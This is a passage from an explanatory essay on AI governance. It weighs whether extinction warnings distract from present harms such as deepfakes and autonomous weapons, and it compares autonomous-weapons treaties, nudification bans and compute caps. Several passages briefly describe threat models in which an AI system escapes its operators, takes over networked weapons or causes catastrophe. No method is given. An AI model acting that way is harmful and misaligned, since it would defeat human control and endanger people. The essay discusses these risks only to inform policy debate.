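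The bigger limitation is that a participant could give both kinds of risk a 9, whereas someone with one free evening for a campaign meeting has to choose between them. Five headlines are also much less exposure than months of news coverage. Hoes described the result more cautiously than the paper's title does, telling the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones.

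The news has also changed since 2024. Fortune (2026) reported that a post by Jacob Coxon about an AI catastrophe passed 100 million views within days in September 2026. A nearly identical post by Jan Leike, who resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, had 6.1 million views. Any effect on attention to present harms that was too small to find in 2024 could be larger now, although viewing a post takes only a moment and may not change anyone's priorities.

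Grunewald's search data agree with the experiments but are much weaker evidence. He estimated how searches on other topics changed when searches about extinction from AI rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much a series usually varies. Searches for the Algorithmic Justice League rose by about 0.3 standard deviations, and searches for copyright fell by about 0.3. Searches for lethal autonomous weapons rose by an estimated 0.1, which he could not distinguish from zero. Searches for those weapons fell by half a standard deviation after extinction entered the news in spring 2023, but he found no sign in his model that the extinction debate was the reason. Grunewald admitted that the model was wrong in detail, because other events probably affected both sets of searches.

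He also found that well-known critics, including Whittaker, gained Twitter followers at least as fast during the extinction debate as before it, so the controversy may even have helped them. But some of the new followers were probably more interested in the argument than in its subject.

At least one prominent critic, Arvind Narayanan, has stopped believing that warnings about extinction distract from present harms. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), he, Seth Lazar and Jeremy Howard doubted that the threat was as pressing as pandemics or nuclear war. They argued that the executives who signed the statement should shut down their data centres if they really thought that current systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone. When Hoes and Gilardi's paper came out, Narayanan wrote that he had been wrong about distraction and had changed his mind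 more than a year earlier. He could still think extinction a poor priority, since a warning can be mistaken without distracting people from present harms.

### Warnings that move people to act

People who worry about AI don't necessarily act on that worry, and campaigners need them to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested which messages about AI would make Americans most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, jobs, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In October 2025, 1,063 people answered 15 questions each. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the respondent picked the most and the least compelling.

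This method forces people to choose, unlike the ratings in the Zurich experiments. Jobs came first on average, children second and existential risk last. People aged 18 to 24 ranked it slightly higher, at fourth of the six themes. The three messages about children were the most consistent, with little difference between the best and the worst.

If extinction warnings are the least persuasive, they are unlikely to draw many people away from campaigns about jobs or children. The researchers' search data also fit this. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the 2023 extinction statement and the Bletchley summit, then rose in August 2025 with news of a 16-year-old's suicide after conversations with a chatbot. Trippenbach and colleagues warn that search data are volatile and don't necessarily predict lasting political activity.

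However, the scores are only relative, so someone inspired by all 18 messages could have given the same answers as someone inspired by none. Respondents also only predicted what would move them, and the study did not measure actions such as signing petitions.

The test provides little evidence about international rules on weapons or deepfakes. Its six themes did not include autonomous weapons or sexual deepfakes, and all the respondents were in one country. Signing a petition about jobs is also very different from supporting a treaty, which might require voters to accept that their own army will give something up.

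Trippenbach and colleagues share the fear of catastrophe behind the extinction warnings. They want to use more familiar worries to build support for measures that would also reduce that risk, such as safety tests before release, independent audits and liability. Several of them work for organisations that try to influence public opinion or policy on AI. That gives them an interest in finding messages that work, but little interest in finding that their own main concern works worst.

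### Lawmakers' time

Legislatures and diplomats can attend to fewer issues at once than the public can, so distraction is more plausible there. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) divide the argument into two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk has four effects: more hype and investment, executives dominating policy discussions, companies steering debate towards the future, and politicians writing laws for future AI. The second is that these effects distract from present harms. For each effect, they asked whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether, if so, it would distract anyone.

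They found the opposite effect on legislation in California. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. He objected that the bill might burden the state's companies, and that its focus on large models ignored smaller, specialised ones that could be just as dangerous. Grunewald had made a similar argument about President Biden's executive order of October 2023. The order covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses, although anyone who believed in distraction might have expected it to neglect present harms. Members of Congress also introduced bills on deepfakes and election interference that autumn.

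Later events strengthen the point for deepfakes. The American removal law and the EU's ban on nudification tools both came after 2024, as warnings about superintelligence grew louder. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* recounts that Britain's House of Lords also insisted that exaggerated fears for humanity's survival must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems.

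Still, a list of laws that passed doesn't show which others would have passed without the concern about catastrophic risk. California's legislators worked for months on the bill that Newsom vetoed, and they might otherwise have used some of that time to write a better law on deepfakes. Swoboda and colleagues concede that warnings of catastrophe could distract somewhat from present harms, but they doubt the effect is significant. One of them works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about catastrophic risk, but readers can check the Californian record themselves.

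Their answer to Nature's complaint about executives is less complete. They point out that tobacco and energy companies dominated policy debates without warning of extinction, and that many academics also signed the 2023 statement. Wealth and connections are therefore the more likely explanation for executives' influence in general. But a warning from the head of an AI company could still get that person into meetings to which victims of deepfakes aren't invited.

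The best evidence that concern about superintelligence distracts from present harms comes from international meetings. Grunewald noted that three of the four discussions of risk at Bletchley in 2023 concerned subjects related to extinction. He thought this gave the critics only weak support, because a global meeting has good reason to choose global dangers, just as a climate summit doesn't discuss litter. But he didn't find the environmental comparison entirely reassuring, because the few environmentalists who care only about present damage sometimes complain that climate change absorbs all the attention. Later AI summits turned to investment, which also competed with present harms for a place on the agenda.

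Concern about superintelligence can't explain much of the failure to agree on a treaty on autonomous weapons. States began discussing these weapons long before most governments had heard of superintelligence, and the main obstacle is that Russia and the United States don't want a treaty and can block one. Neither has said that preparing for superintelligence keeps it from negotiating, though more attention to the weapons might embarrass them.

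The experts who advise governments also seem to have remained concerned about present harms. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked experts to choose, from 24 kinds of AI risk, the three that worried them most for 2025 to 2030. Random choices would have given each risk 12.5%. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by centralisation of power with 23.5%, disinformation with 22.1% and dangerous capabilities in AI systems with 21.6%. No single risk dominates, and the list includes both harms that have begun and harms that may come. One survey can't show whether the same experts would have answered differently without three years of warnings.

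This evidence makes the claim about lawmakers unlikely for national laws on deepfakes. The claim is more believable for summits, where time is short and the host picks the subject. The 2026 research review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* still treats the effect on institutions' agendas as an open question. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can leave documented harms less visible.

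### Money

One critic argued in an essay for Undark that money and attention are finite in practice, so putting speculative risks first leaves less for other problems. This is certainly true of a single foundation with a fixed budget. Whether it is true of all funding depends on where the money for work on superintelligence risks comes from.

Grunewald looked at grants from two large American foundations to organisations that work on present harms. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, or about $114,000 a year. In August 2023, three months after the extinction statement, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, or about $443,000 a year. That November ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on present harms. He added that foundations can take many months to decide on grants, so a change in their priorities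 might not have been visible yet.

These figures make it unlikely that funding for work on present harms collapsed in 2023, but they don't rule out a smaller diversion. Suppose funders give $10 million a year to work on present harms and $10 million to preventing catastrophe, and later give $12 million and $30 million. Funding for work on present harms has grown by 20%, but its share has fallen from 50% to 29%. If the extra $20 million for preventing catastrophe came from donors who only care about extinction, work on present harms lost nothing. If half of it came from donors who would otherwise have funded help for deepfake victims, work on present harms lost $10 million a year, even though its budget grew.

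A good test would track individual donors over several years to see whether those who began funding work on catastrophe cut their other AI grants. It would also have to track researchers, since an engineer who studies how to control superintelligence is not building tools to find abusive images. Grunewald's figures don't track individual donors or researchers, and they stop in 2023. The claim about money is therefore the least tested of the three, and people on both sides should be less confident about it than they usually are.

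Nature was referring to a different flow of money, from investors to AI companies. Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion. But Swoboda and colleagues think the success of ChatGPT explains both the investment and the fear of extinction, which is more plausible than the idea that this fear was what mainly attracted investors.

### Do present harms crowd out preparation for catastrophe?

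Some people who fear superintelligence make the opposite complaint. They worry that campaigns about bias or deepfakes use up money, talent and political goodwill that could go towards preventing a catastrophe. A government might also pass a law on fake images, announce that it has dealt with AI, and move on.

Huw Price and Matthew Connelly, in *Nature and the machines*, criticised Nature for ignoring the consequences of being wrong. Hoes and Gilardi cite a survey of machine-learning researchers whose median estimate was a 5% chance that human-level AI leads to an outcome such as extinction. Even a one in 1,000 chance of killing 8 billion people would mean 8 million expected deaths, far more than anyone attributes to autonomous weapons or deepfakes. A sceptic can reply that nobody knows how to distinguish that probability from one in a billion, which would mean eight expected deaths. So the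 argument mainly persuades people who already think the probability isn't tiny. It also explains only why neglecting catastrophe would be bad, not whether attention to present harms causes that neglect.

There is less evidence on the reverse claim, that concern about present harms draws attention away from catastrophic risk, than on the original. The Zurich experiments could have tested it, because one group read only about immediate risks, but the effect sizes in the paper's main text concern the group that read about catastrophe. In 2024, California's deepfake bills became law while Newsom vetoed the bill on catastrophic risk, which fits the reverse claim better than the original. But his worry about burdening companies might have led to the veto even without any concern about deepfakes.

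Trippenbach and colleagues describe how their own strategy could let present harms crowd out preparation for catastrophe. Campaigns about children and chatbots might end in parental controls or content warnings that calm the public without giving regulators any new ability to test or restrain powerful models. The same could happen with deepfakes. A 48-hour removal rule helps victims, but a government learns almost nothing about advanced AI from enforcing it. A duty to test models and report incidents could help against both kinds of danger. How much campaigns against present harms compete with preparation for catastrophe therefore depends partly on which rules the campaigners ask for.

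## Can people who disagree about superintelligence support the same rules?

People often support the same rule for different reasons. One voter wants to protect a rare frog because every species matters in itself, and another because its skin might contain a useful drug. They can support the same law without settling which of them is right. In the 1990s the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein called this an incompletely theorized agreement, and used the idea to explain how judges with opposed philosophies decide constitutional cases together.

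Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, proposed such agreements for AI policy so that people worried about present harms and people worried about long-term risk could work on the same measures. For them, the disagreement must be hard to resolve soon, because decisive evidence is unavailable or there is too little time to argue it through. The two groups must also share an urgent practical problem. One precedent they cite is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948, which governments with very different religions and ideologies adopted with no votes against.

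Both conditions seem to hold for present AI harms, though the first may not hold for long. If AI far more capable than today's arrives in the next few years, events will settle much of the argument about superintelligence.

Stix and Maas assume that experts influence governments more when they present a common position, and cite three historical cases. In nanotechnology, a public quarrel in 2003 between Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley made the field look hopelessly split. In 1975, biologists and lawyers meeting at Asilomar in California agreed on safety standards for genetic engineering. Scientists who opposed missile defences also agreed on a policy goal, which helped produce the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. These cases are only weak evidence about AI, because the experts in the two successes seem to have largely agreed on the danger as well as the remedy.

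### Where the two groups might agree

Stix and Maas name military AI as a suitable area because activists, lawyers and organisations with both kinds of worry had already worked together on it for years. They also name the integrity of public discourse, since a society that can't tell what is true will handle present and future dangers badly. Their example is policy against AI disinformation.

That second choice looks weaker now than it did in 2021. There is little evidence that political deepfakes have changed elections, and governments can misuse rules against falsehood. The harm from sexual deepfakes is much better documented, but they fit neither area well. People who fear superintelligence can support banning them out of ordinary concern for the victims, though they have no special reason to put that ban first.

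Another argument for cooperation is that present and future harms have the same causes. Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, identified two: developers don't know how to make AI reliably behave as they intend, and competition pushes organisations to deploy it without enough checks. They proposed remedies that included independent audits, human oversight of critical decisions, and avoiding lethal autonomous weapons. Baum (2016) had made a similar point. A drone programmed to kill terrorists might also kill civilians, and a superintelligence designed to trade shares might attack people, each as a side effect of pursuing its goal.

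This account of the causes fits a drone that mistakes a tractor for a tank, but not a nudification site, whose software does what its owner and customers want. Research on making AI follow instructions would not help the women in the site's pictures, and might make the software work better.

### The campaign against autonomous weapons

The best test of the proposal is a campaign that both groups joined. In 2015, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit founded in 2014 to steer powerful technologies away from extreme risks, helped organise an open letter on autonomous weapons. More than 1,700 AI and robotics researchers had signed it by the day it was announced (Tegmark, 2015, *Open letter on AI weapons*). The institute still campaigns for a treaty.

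In *FLI's Position on Autonomous Weapons*, Jones (2020) was open about the long-term motive for regulating these weapons, calling their governance an early test of whether states can coordinate on AI at all. Jones also warned that letting software decide to kill would set a terrible precedent for controlling more powerful systems. Other reasons Jones gave don't depend on any view about superintelligence, such as unreliable software, accidental escalation and cheap drones that a small group could use for mass killing. Human-rights organisations in the same campaign care mainly about civilians and the law of war. FLI and these organisations could both ask for a binding instrument without first persuading each other to share their concerns.

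Support for a treaty has grown. Jones counted 30 countries in favour of a ban in 2020, and by 2026 campaigners counted 130 in favour of a binding instrument, which is easier to support than a ban. These counts don't show how much FLI contributed, but they make it hard to argue that its unusual motive put governments off.

Stix and Maas admit three weaknesses of incompletely theorized agreements, and the weapons campaign is exposed to all of them.

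An agreement between people with different reasons for supporting it may break when circumstances change, because they haven't worked out in advance where their agreement ends. Suppose trials showed that autonomous drones hit far fewer civilians than piloted ones, a possibility the campaign against them had never needed to discuss. Someone who joined the campaign to protect civilians might then leave, while someone who joined to keep lethal decisions away from machines would stay.

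The second weakness is that a quick agreement on one policy can cut short the debate that would have led both groups to a better one. Jones listed AI that supports human decisions or helps to identify legitimate targets among the acceptable and beneficial military uses. AI targeting aids perform those functions, and they account for nearly all the documented harm to civilians. The statement predates the wars in Gaza and Iran, so it would be unfair to blame FLI for not foreseeing them, and governments, not campaigners, decided what the CCW talks would cover. Still, a coalition held together by opposition to "killer robots" has little incentive to reconsider what it should oppose, since some members might disagree about software that advises a human.

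The third weakness is that people may settle on a vague principle, such as "human control", and mistake it for a policy. A military lawyer may take the phrase to mean that a commander understands the weapon before launching it, while a campaigner may take it to mean that a person approves each strike. Stix and Maas recommend tying an agreement to something concrete, such as a certificate that a product has passed named safety tests. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would be much more concrete than a general duty to keep humans in control.

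### Would a weapons treaty make later agreements easier?

For people who mainly fear superintelligence, much of the appeal of a weapons treaty is that it might make later agreements easier. Diplomats would get practice in negotiating about software, governments would learn to check each other's claims, and a rival that kept one promise would be easier to trust with the next. Most general AI agreements exclude military uses, so the weapons talks are one of the few places where rival armed forces have to discuss AI. Jones wrote that if states can't avoid an arms race in these weapons, it is nearly impossible to see how they would avoid a reckless race towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do virtually everything a person can.

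Some people who share FLI's fears object that companies may well build the first such system to do science or make money, in which case experience with arms control might not help much. A badly designed treaty could also fail publicly. If armies complied by having an officer approve every target without checking it, opponents of the next agreement could cite this as proof that AI treaties don't work. The attempt could also use up goodwill and diplomatic effort that a more important agreement will need. Defenders of the treaty reply that the supply of goodwill isn't fixed, and that one agreement often makes the next one easier.

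The history of nuclear treaties gives the defenders some support. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed in 1963 to stop most nuclear tests. All three joined the non-proliferation treaty in 1968, and the two superpowers limited missile defences in 1972. The same governments and many of the same officials took part throughout. But the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had frightened all of them, and they might have agreed to the later treaties out of that fear even without the first.

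Governments and campaigners learned how to make treaties without the great powers when they banned landmines and cluster munitions. Many of them took the same approach to nuclear weapons in 2017, with a treaty that no nuclear-armed state has joined. That experience would be of limited use for regulating superintelligence, because the United States and China hold about 90% of the computing power in the world's largest AI supercomputers.

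The value of an autonomous weapons treaty as a step toward rules on superintelligence depends heavily on who signs it. If the United States and China both joined, the experience would be directly relevant. If about 100 other countries adopted a treaty without them, it could still protect civilians and slow the trade in these weapons, but it would not give the American and Chinese governments practice in working under shared rules.

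Only some of the technical lessons from weapons rules would apply to limits on advanced AI. Checking a weapons rule means examining records of strikes and the visible features of drones, while checking a limit on advanced AI would mean counting chips and inspecting data centres. The habit of reporting incidents and answering a rival's questions about them could carry over.

Thirteen years of talks in Geneva have produced no treaty, which is a very bad sign by Jones's reasoning. But Russia is one of the main obstacles there, and it has little of the computing power that advanced AI needs. The United States and China also reached their narrow 2026 deal on AI incidents without a weapons treaty to build on. The failure in Geneva is discouraging, particularly because the United States contributed to it, but it doesn't reliably show what those two countries could agree on if both were frightened.

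### Could many smaller harms add up to a catastrophe?

The two groups would have more in common if present harms could themselves cause a catastrophe. Kasirzadeh (2024) describes two routes to catastrophe in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*. On the *decisive* route, a superintelligent system causes disaster abruptly. On the *accumulative* route, smaller harms weaken economies, governments and public trust until a shock that people could once have absorbed causes an irreversible collapse.

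Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative route with a story set in 2040, about a catastrophe that no single AI system planned. Deepfakes and personalised propaganda have made reasonable public debate nearly impossible. Automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and attackers can easily get into larger networks through household devices. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people who already distrust their governments start rioting, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

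Years of smaller harms can make a large shock much more likely to cause collapse. Suppose a country hit by a huge blackout avoids collapse if at least one of four safeguards holds up: reserve power, the banks, public trust or the government. If each fails 10% of the time, independently of the others, all four fail once in 10,000 blackouts. If smaller harms raise each figure to 50%, all four fail once in 16. Making each safeguard five times as likely to fail therefore makes collapse 625 times as likely.

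Kasirzadeh answers two objections. The first is that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that today's world is far more connected, as the spread of COVID-19 showed, so a local failure can quickly become a global one. This explains how a collapse could spread, but not why it would be permanent, as it would have to be to count as existential. The second objection is that so many interacting causes are too complex to predict. Kasirzadeh agrees that they are complex and sees this as a reason to monitor them.

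Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, raises a different problem. The feedback in these scenarios only makes things worse, as if people would watch their society fall apart without organising to stop it. But frightening trends produce protests, strikes and new laws. This happened on a small scale in January 2026, when X changed the rules for its chatbot, Grok, twice within a week under pressure from governments and the public. People who saw the first of the four safeguards in the calculation weaken would probably repair it before the other three weakened too.

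This objection makes the accumulative route less likely but doesn't rule it out, because a society that resists is not necessarily safer. Kasirzadeh allows for partial recoveries, and describes a case in which citizens who object to surveillance get more of it. Jedlička also thinks that expecting advanced AI could alone cause serious social conflict.

Even if Kasirzadeh is right, the argument gives people who fear catastrophe more reason to care about some present harms than others. It applies to cyberattacks, political deepfakes and military AI. It applies much less to sexual deepfakes, which ruin individual lives but play no part in the 2040 scenario. Kasirzadeh also recommends a different remedy for each route to catastrophe, with central control of the most advanced AI, similar to nuclear non-proliferation, for the decisive route and a network of bodies monitoring different sectors for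 the accumulative one.

### Three rules compared

People with different motives for regulating AI disagree most clearly about what to restrict. Many people who fear superintelligence want to limit how developers build the most powerful models. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed banning AI systems whose development uses more than an agreed amount of computing power. The table compares this proposal with a rule on using autonomous weapons, like the one the Red Cross proposes, and a ban on nudification tools, like the European Union's.

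| Rule | What it restricts | When it applies | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule on using autonomous weapons | What armies may let a weapon attack, where, and for how long | When a commander activates the weapon | Targeting aids, unlawful strikes that people order, and all harm outside war |
| Ban on nudification tools | Supplying AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent | When a supplier offers the tool | Models people already run at home, fraud and political fakes |
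| Limit on training powerful models | How much computing power a developer may use | Before the model exists | Drones, nudification tools and anything else that smaller or existing models can do |

None of these rules could replace another. A limit on training would leave every current drone and nudification site in operation. The weapons rule and the nudification ban would let a company build a system that nobody could control, as long as it wasn't a weapon or a tool for making fake nude images.

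Someone who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy can support rules on weapons and nudification tools, but would see training limits as giving up models that might help doctors and engineers, with no benefit in return. Someone who expects superintelligence in two years might support all three rules but care far more about training limits. The two groups can therefore reach an incompletely theorized agreement on weapons and nudification tools, meaning they agree on the rules without agreeing on the reasons, though they would put very different amounts of effort into it. They can't do this for training limits, because support for those limits depends on what people believe about superintelligence.

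The weapons rule has one direct link to the fear of losing control of AI. A system that escaped its operators would be more dangerous if armies had already connected thousands of weapons to software that can fire them without a person. The rule could leave fewer such weapons for the system to take over, though it wouldn't restrain the system itself.

### Resilience or restriction?

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, the computer scientists who examined the election deepfakes of 2024, oppose strict limits on AI. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, they argued that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things worse. Their main approach to catastrophic risk is resilience, a society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it.

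*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a 2026 paper from the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI with nuclear weapons. Nuclear non-proliferation was at least partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. The paper argues that AI has no equivalent and that openly available models are only months behind the best ones. A government that wanted to keep dangerous abilities out of circulation would therefore need ever stricter controls, perhaps including licences for new models and limits on where researchers may work. If a technical breakthrough then made training cheap, those controls would fail, and society, having relied on them alone, would be unprepared.

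Kapoor and Narayanan's main example of the alternative is computer security. Programs that find software flaws faster than any person have been free to download for years, and defenders used them to fix their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan want similar help for schools, hospitals and power grids, and stricter screening of orders for synthetic DNA. They admit that this needs many agencies to work well together, which often doesn't happen in the US government.

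Resilience works best when a defender can block an attack or repair the damage. This is largely possible with cyberattacks, but much less so with autonomous weapons and deepfakes. Nobody can undo a death from a mistaken strike, and a woman can't install software that stops a stranger from making a deepfake of her. Removing deepfakes quickly and supporting victims would help, but mostly after the harm has begun.

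Kapoor and Narayanan's own test would allow rules on both autonomous weapons and deepfakes. They consider a measure more "extraordinary" the more it rests on anticipated harm, restricts people who aren't directly responsible, and bypasses normal lawmaking.

- A ban on nudification tools responds to proven harm, mostly burdens suppliers who intend it, and can go through parliaments in the usual way.
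- A weapons treaty would be more precautionary, but it would restrict the armies that do the killing, and governments would ratify it openly.
- A limit on training is the most precautionary of the three. Where the danger is misuse, it also burdens developers for what other people might do. Where the danger is that a developer loses control of its own system, though, the developer would be responsible.

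The legal reviews site Jotwell likewise notes that their argument does not extend to laws on present harms such as deepfakes.

Miotti (2026) makes the opposite case in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, arguing that no country gains by building AI much more capable than people, because nobody knows how to control it, and that even a company that found a way to control it couldn't stop a careless rival. Miotti also argues that AI does have a physical bottleneck. One company in Taiwan makes nearly all the most advanced AI chips, one Dutch company makes the machines needed to produce them, and satellites can spot the huge data centres where developers train models. Treaty members could use sanctions and export controls against outsiders. But they would have to act soon, because better algorithms and chips may eventually make the necessary resources too small to monitor.

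Jerry Kaplan, who teaches about the social effects of AI at Stanford, replied in *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, published in Persuasion. He argues that no test separates superintelligence from existing AI, so nobody could say what the treaty banned, and that a data centre might also be streaming films or processing shopping orders. Kaplan doesn't believe that AI will develop goals of its own, and would regulate harmful uses instead.

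Kaplan's point about definitions is a serious problem for a ban on "superintelligence", but less so for Miotti's earlier cap on computing power, which inspectors could in principle measure. The difficulty there is choosing the limit and keeping it up to date. Suppose a dangerous model would need ten times the permitted computing power, and better methods halve that requirement every year. The cap would stop working in a little over three years unless governments lowered it. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) wants an international body to enforce a ban on large-scale training, but acknowledges that compliance would be hard to verify.

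The two sides are partly talking about different things when they discuss the physical bottleneck. Chips are a bottleneck for training the largest models, but not for copying a finished one. The gap of a few months exists partly because several countries train large models, so a restriction in one of them achieves little. A treaty that included both the United States and China could achieve more. Kapoor and Narayanan's argument is therefore stronger against one country restricting AI by itself than against the treaty Miotti wants, which would be far harder to get.

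### What the opposing camps have agreed on

People with opposite expectations about AI already support a set of measures that fall between the nudification ban and the training limit. In November 2025, three contributors to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI quickly transforms the world, wrote a joint statement with Kapoor and Narayanan in Asterisk. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* calls for disclosure of developers' safety measures, independent audits, stronger protection for whistleblowers, and governments with enough expertise to follow the technology. Both sides also agreed that current AI should not have autonomous control over critical systems such as nuclear weapons.

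This is probably the clearest incompletely theorized agreement in AI policy so far, and most of it is specific enough to avoid the problem of vague principles. But it does little for the victims of present harms, because audits of leading developers would miss most nudification sites and military drones. People who want rules on those would have to ask for them separately.

In the joint statement, all five said that "strong AGI", meaning AGI that is also faster and cheaper than people, would probably not arrive before 2029. The three who worked on *AI 2027* gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035.

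### If much more capable AI is only a few years away

That shared forecast lasted about a year. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All its authors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027, unless development is deliberately and substantially slowed. They put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35–65%. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up one leading company's research. Another forecasting group, Sentinel, moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, as Nextgov/FCW reported in *'I was seriously wrong'* (2026).

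International rules take longer to make than these dates allow. The CCW's experts have until 2028 to write a text on autonomous weapons, and governments would then need time to ratify it. The protocol on blinding lasers took almost three years to come into force after its adoption in 1995. At the same pace, a binding protocol on autonomous weapons would come into force in about 2031.

Whether a treaty is worth negotiating depends on the chance that advanced AI makes it useless before it takes effect. Suppose the talks take 10 units of effort and the treaty then prevents 5 units of harm a year for 20 years, or 100 in total. The talks are worth the effort unless that chance is above 90%. If the treaty would prevent harm for only five years, the total is 25 and the threshold falls to 60%.

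The arrival of advanced AI would not necessarily make the treaty useless. If AI causes human extinction, the treaty will have been pointless. But if people survive and keep control, armies will have much better autonomous weapons, and a rule on them may matter more than it does now.

Negotiating and enforcing rules takes people's time, and what else those people could do varies by harm. A prosecutor who handles sexual deepfakes wouldn't be much use inspecting data centres, so enforcing the EU's ban takes almost nothing away from preparing for superintelligence. Some disarmament diplomats could switch to talks on advanced AI, and presidents and foreign ministers have the least time to spare. Someone who believes the new forecasts could reasonably want officials to continue the Geneva talks while leaders spend their next summit on the most capable models.

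People who expect superintelligence sooner also have more reason to favour rules that work quickly. The EU's nudification ban already applies, and a country that copied it could protect people within a year or two, which is worthwhile even if superintelligence arrives in 2030. Treaties that need dozens of ratifications look less attractive, as do resilience measures that depend on laws and budgets that take years. Still, better-protected hospitals and power grids would be useful on almost any timetable.

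Governments should be careful about rebuilding their plans around each new forecast. The median forecasts of the three *AI 2027* authors moved two to four years later between April and November 2025, and then the group's forecasts moved much earlier in 2026. The latest change may well be right, but a three-year negotiation will span several such revisions.

The forecasts change little for Kapoor and Narayanan unless they come true. In the joint statement, they accepted that their view of AI as a normal technology will have failed if strong AGI is developed and deployed within a decade. People who already expect that won't want to wait for proof, because a limit on training helps only if it comes before the dangerous model.
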